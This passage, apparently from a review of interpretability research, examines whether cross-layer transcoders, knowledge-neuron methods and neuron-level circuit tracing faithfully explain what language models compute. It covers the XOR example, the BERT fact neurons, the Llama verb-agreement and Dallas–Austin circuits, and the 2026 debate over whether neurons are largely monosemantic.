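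A similar problem affects circuits that researchers trace through a substitute for the model. A transcoder is a network that predicts an MLP layer's output from its input using a few active features. Researchers can replace every MLP layer with a transcoder and follow how one feature affects the next. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature found in one layer can also write directly to all later layers, so when several layers strengthen the same feature, the circuit needs to show it only once.

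*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that the same freedom can erase real steps. Its example is a two-layer network that computes "(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)", with +1 for true and −1 for false in the inputs. The first layer computes

$$e = [a-b-1]_+, \quad f = [b-a-1]_+, \quad g = [c-d-1]_+, \quad h = [d-c-1]_+,$$

where $[\;]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1, and if they agree, both are 0. The same holds for $g$ and $h$ with the other two inputs. The second layer then computes

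$$i = [e+f+g+h-1]_+,$$

which is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 inputs, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. It had learned a lookup table in the first layer, with one feature for each of the four inputs whose answer is "true", and wrote the final answer from there. A circuit traced through it would show the inputs determining the answer in one step. The real network uses two steps, and it no longer produces the right answer when the path from the first layer to the second is blocked. An ordinary transcoder trained for each layer separately recovered both steps.

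The usual training penalty favours the shortcut because it grows with the length of everything a feature writes, joined into one long vector. Two separate features that each write a vector of length 1 add 2 to the penalty. One feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers adds only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Some versions of the method penalise only the number of active features, so writing to an extra layer adds nothing to the penalty.

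In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had over three times as many active features as later layers, while transcoders for separate layers had similar numbers throughout. This fits the explanation but is weak evidence of lost steps, because the method is meant to show a persistent feature only once, which would also move features towards the early layers.

When Gemma-2-2B completes a passage of a software licence with "sell", separate transcoders contain features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls, and suppressing them made the model write "selling" instead. The cross-layer transcoder had no such features, and its circuit suggested that the model had memorised the licence. Nobody knows the true mechanism in this case, and separate transcoders can also mislead. The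 Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal of interpretability research, had earlier described examples, based on a network that computes absolute values, in which a transcoder's mechanism differs from the network's.

One proposed fix is to penalise separately what a feature writes to each layer, so that two vectors of length 1 add 2 to the penalty whether they come from one feature or two. The researchers had not tried this when they published, and someone who had tried a similar penalty on a Qwen 3 model replied that the features were spread over the layers much as before. A more direct check is to block what one layer passes to the next in the original model. The behaviour should survive if the layers only reinforce a shared feature, but fail if a later layer needs the earlier layer's result.

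## What neurons write to the output, and the case for neuron-level explanations

A sparse probe selects a neuron based on when it is active. The neuron's effect on the model also depends on the fixed vector it adds to the residual stream, which a researcher can read from the weights. Even if two neurons have identical activations, one's output vector may raise the probability of "Austin" while the other's adds almost nothing.

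### The words a neuron promotes

Neuron $j$ adds its activation $a_j$ times column $j$ of $W_{\text{out}}$ to the stream. At the end of the model, normalisation divides the stream by a factor $s$, and the model gives each word $t$ a score by multiplying the result by a vector $u_t$. With $s$ fixed at its value for the current input, the neuron's direct contribution to the word's score is

$$\frac{a_j\,(u_t \cdot W_{\text{out},j})}{s}.$$

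Suppose a neuron's output vector is (0.5, −0.25), the vectors for "Austin" and "Dallas" are (2, 0) and (0, 2), and $s = 2$. At an activation of 4, the neuron adds 2 to the score for "Austin" and subtracts 1 from the score for "Dallas". Probabilities depend on the exponentials of the scores, so these changes multiply the odds of "Austin" over "Dallas" by $e^3$, or about 20. At an activation of −4, the neuron divides those odds by about 20. Many recent models allow strongly negative activations because they multiply a gate, which determines whether the neuron is active, by a second weighted sum that can be positive or negative.

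The formula leaves out what later layers do with the neuron's output, which may be most of the effect if the neuron is in an early layer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It also estimates the effect through later layers. For each layer, researchers calculate how a small change in the residual stream there would change the stream at the end of the model, then average the resulting matrices over many positions in text. Multiplying a neuron's output vector by its layer's average matrix, and then by the word vectors, gives the words that the neuron tends to promote. The average can be wrong about a particular sentence, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that very noisy gradients at some positions corrupt it.

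### Knowledge neurons

Researchers were choosing neurons by their effect on the output years before the J-lens. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind individual facts in a version of BERT with 36,864 MLP neurons. They treated each MLP layer as a memory, in which a neuron's input weights are a key that matches certain inputs and its output vector is the value that the layer then retrieves. To find the neurons for a fact such as "The capital of Ireland is Dublin", they followed these steps:

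1. Write the fact in several ways, leaving the answer blank.
2. For each prompt and each neuron, raise the activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps, and add up the gradients of the correct answer's probability to get a score.
3. Keep the neurons that score more than 20% of the highest score for that prompt.
4. Keep only neurons that pass on more than 70% of the prompts, then adjust this threshold until the average number per fact is between two and five.

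This gave an average of 4.13 neurons per fact over 27,738 facts. The average is small largely because of step 4, so it isn't evidence that BERT stores a fact in about four neurons.

Setting the selected neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. In a comparison group of neurons chosen only for high activation, zeroing lowered the probability by 1.5% and doubling lowered it by 1.3%.

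The result for zeroing is weaker evidence than it seems. If $P(v)$ is the probability of the correct answer when neuron $j$ has activation $v$, the score in step 2 approximates

$$a_j \int_0^1 P'(\alpha a_j)\,d\alpha = P(a_j) - P(0).$$

Dai and colleagues selected the neurons that caused the largest drops in probability when zeroed individually. They then found that removing these neurons did damage, which the selection had already made likely. They had not selected the comparison neurons for their effect. The experiment that doubled the neurons' activations is better evidence because the selection never considered activations above their normal values.

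Dai and colleagues also measured the neurons' activation on web texts that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, with the answer hidden. The average activation was 0.485 on these texts, 0.019 on texts collected for the first part alone, and −0.018 on random prompts. But in the second group, the hidden word was random, so some of the neurons might respond to any blank that calls for a city, for example, rather than to the particular fact. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts of different kinds shared almost none. This suggests some of the neurons concern the relation "capital of" more than any one capital.

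### The same method applied to grammar

*What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same procedure to grammatical number. It used 1,000 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether a word such as "this" or "those" agreed with the noun after it. In BERT, one neuron had a high score for both "this" and "that", and another for both "these" and "those". The method localised a rule of grammar as narrowly as it localised facts, although it again adjusted its threshold to find between two and five neurons.

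Suppressing these neurons changed the probabilities of the words but had only a limited effect on which word the model ranked first. This is compatible with the original result, since a 29% drop would lower a probability of 0.60 to about 0.43, which could easily leave the correct answer in first place.

Niu and colleagues also tested whether edits behave like changes in knowledge. If they do, a model edited to give Rome as the capital of Canada should also give Canada as the country whose capital is Rome, and an edit about what treats a toothache should carry over to "tooth pain". The editing methods they tested, including ROME, which rewrites the weights of an MLP layer to replace a fact, did poorly on both tests. They concluded that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

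Edited neurons that fail the symmetry test may still have a causal role. A model might learn "Canada's capital is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" separately, so that changing one leaves the other intact. The neurons would then help produce the answer in one phrasing, which is a much narrower role than storing the fact. The grammar experiments support this reading because they show that the procedure finds neurons that affect chosen words whether or not those words express a fact.

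### Tracing circuits through neurons

Interest in neurons declined partly because so many seemed polysemantic, and researchers turned to sparse autoencoders and transcoders instead. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these substitutes gave smaller circuits than neurons did. The tests used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and four kinds of sentence in which a verb has to agree with its subject. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has".

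For each kind of sentence, they ranked units on 300 pairs of examples and tested the best ones on 40 new pairs. They compared seven kinds of unit. Four came from the model itself: MLP neurons, and the entries of the MLP output, the attention output and the residual stream. The other three were SAE features of the MLP output, attention output and residual stream. If $m$ is the model's average margin in favour of the correct verb, the score for a circuit $C$ was

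$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(C)$ is the margin with every unit outside $C$ set to its mean, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the margin with all the units set to their means. A sufficient circuit scores 1. The team also calculated the score after ablating the circuit instead of the units outside it, which should give 0 if the circuit is necessary.

When the team ranked units by integrated gradients, a method similar to that of Dai and colleagues, circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output entries, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. The gap with SAE features closed when the team used RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations when calculating the gradients. Both scores were then nearly perfect with about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons. Neuron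 circuits were also smaller than the alternatives when the team ranked units without the matched sentences, and tests on two Gemma models supported the same conclusions.

The necessity score is particularly informative because, if the other neurons held a usable copy of the subject's number, the model would still have preferred the right verb after losing these 200. Donnelly and Roegiest found that kind of redundancy when they deleted the sentiment unit and the output classifiers still worked. A different set that overlaps with the 200 might do equally well, and attention can still move the information between words when MLP neurons are ablated. Even so, the necessity score is much stronger evidence of localization than a probe score.

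The connections in these circuits were less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, the team needed about 100,000 connections to recover just over 80% of the margin. So a few hundred neurons can control which verb the model prefers, but explaining how may still be very complicated.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Arora and colleagues also studied how the instruction-tuned version of Llama names the capital of the state containing a given city. Given Dallas, the model might first identify the state as Texas and then recall that its capital is Austin. A group at Anthropic had used cross-layer transcoders to find separate features for these steps in another model.

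The tracing method returned 257 neurons for the Dallas question. The team chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, which a language model had written from the neurons' activations, and sorted them into six groups:

| Group | Neurons | Examples of what the neurons respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | The word "capital" in English or several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | The word "state"; statehood |
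| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | Phrases about capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. For every group except "State", this changed the model's top prediction in the expected way. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states.

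Some of the labels are imprecise. One "Dallas" neuron, for example, responds mainly to Houston. The team also already knew the six groups from the earlier research when they sorted the neurons, and they left out more than 90% of the circuit. The interventions show that the groups have sensible effects, but they don't show what the other 234 neurons contribute. The null result for "State" may mean that its neurons have no important role here, or that other neurons can replace them.

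The best evidence concerns one neuron in the "Say a capital" group. According to its description, it activates on the word "is" in phrases about state capitals. The team multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 in 50 questions about different cities, and in most of them they could change the model's first choice from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron therefore seems to help turn a state into its capital. This experiment covers many questions and uses more moderate changes than the group experiment, so the result is less likely to be due to a lucky example or an extreme activation.

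### One output for several inputs

The descriptions of the Dallas neurons are based on when each neuron is active. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's Fellows Program, shows how much such a description can miss. One neuron in the same Llama model adds "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel, but the neuron's automated description omits the name.

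This neuron promotes the same word in both cases, although it looks polysemantic if judged only by its inputs. A sparse probe trained to detect text about password cracking could select it, and a researcher who then called it a password-cracking neuron would be wrong about its role.

Shone and Dunlap interpreted the neurons' output vectors with the J-lens, and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. These results weaken the case against neuron-level explanations, but they don't show that 99% of neurons have one meaning in every sense. A neuron that responds to ten unrelated topics would still count as contributing one concept at a time. The J-lens also expresses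 every vector in words, so it may poorly describe a neuron that mainly cancels noise or affects where later layers attend.

Their experiments on facts give less support to claims about small sets of neurons. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. This contradicts the simplest version of the knowledge-neuron idea, in which a handful of neurons hold the fact and removing them removes it. The neurons they changed generally represented related concepts, so people might still be able to understand the process even though it involves many neurons.

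In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by both what activates them and what they write to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the model about as well as trained methods did. A neuron can therefore be useful for changing a model's behaviour even if it isn't the best choice for decoding a property, and a probe chosen for its accuracy could leave it out.

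When a neuron's inputs, output vector and effect under intervention all indicate the same role, they are much stronger evidence that the model uses the neuron than decoding is, because a dormant unit or a copy of a signal that later layers don't read would fail at least one of the three tests. They still don't show that the neuron is one of only a few that matter. For example, the French neuron in the larger Pythia model had appropriate activations but only a tiny effect.

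### Are most neurons understandable?

The strongest recent defence of neurons comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay presented as a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. The essay calls the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation its "poles". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

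Cammarata attributes much of the apparent polysemanticity to neurons that start with one concept and expand from it during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", a phrase that does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its inputs had nothing in common.

The example also shows how much the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, since almost any two inputs may seem related if one allows enough intermediate steps. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage changes with this definition and with how many weak activations one includes, and that the closer examinations used relatively small samples.

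The essay also reports that changes to the architecture of InceptionV1, an early image network, made 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, up from almost none. By contrast, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, another early design, explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand than ones based on principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. AlexNet's early architecture may be part of the reason, but the result is still evidence against assuming that neurons are the best units in every network.

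Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

They then traced what activated each neuron and which later parts used its output, and grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest, although some were genuinely polysemantic. AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each, which the team tested in three ways:

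- A judge model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random texts.
- A model used the descriptions to simulate strong activations token by token. Using the simulated activations recovered 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of what was recoverable.
- A model used the descriptions to write new passages, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

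The 95% result is the least informative of these because random texts are easy to reject. A neuron for Colorado and a neuron for American states would both look like Colorado neurons in such a test. The 73% result is better evidence because it measures how much of the neuron's effect the description preserves. All three tests are stricter than asking whether a label sounds right, but they concern single neurons and don't show how few neurons the model needs for a task.

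### Objections to the 2026 results

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), posted days after the paper appeared, objected that the conclusions depend on which texts the team used. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, so the post calls for tests on gibberish, malicious prompts, unusual tokens and patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt. It also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Goodfire's newly written passages extend the evidence somewhat beyond existing text, but they test whether a description can be used to activate a neuron, not whether it still holds on inputs designed to break it. The post reports no experiments, so it identifies a gap in the evidence without showing that the descriptions fail.

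inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested the claim about sparsity on 23 open models. For each model, the study measured how many of the most active neurons one has to keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, meaning ones without separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

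| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Goodfire's own model also looks less sparse when you count every active neuron. The 92.2% excluded a shared expert that processes every token, which the team had left intact. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. But when inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12% were enough to stay within the same limit, so the model is sparser than the 18% suggests.

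Another objection is that neurons inside experts may seem so specific because the router has already sorted the tokens. Each neuron receives only the tokens sent to its expert. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups with groups from a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The study did not yet include this test on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

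The number of neurons needed per token is consistent with the results of Arora and colleagues. Their 200 neurons controlled the choice between two verb forms in sentences built from templates, while the 286,000 in the largest Gemma model preserve its predictions about text in general. But the set of neurons needed also changes with the token, and the earlier comparison of six tasks found that neuron circuits varied greatly between prompts. Each neuron could therefore have a clear role even though no short, fixed list of neurons explains how the model performs a task.
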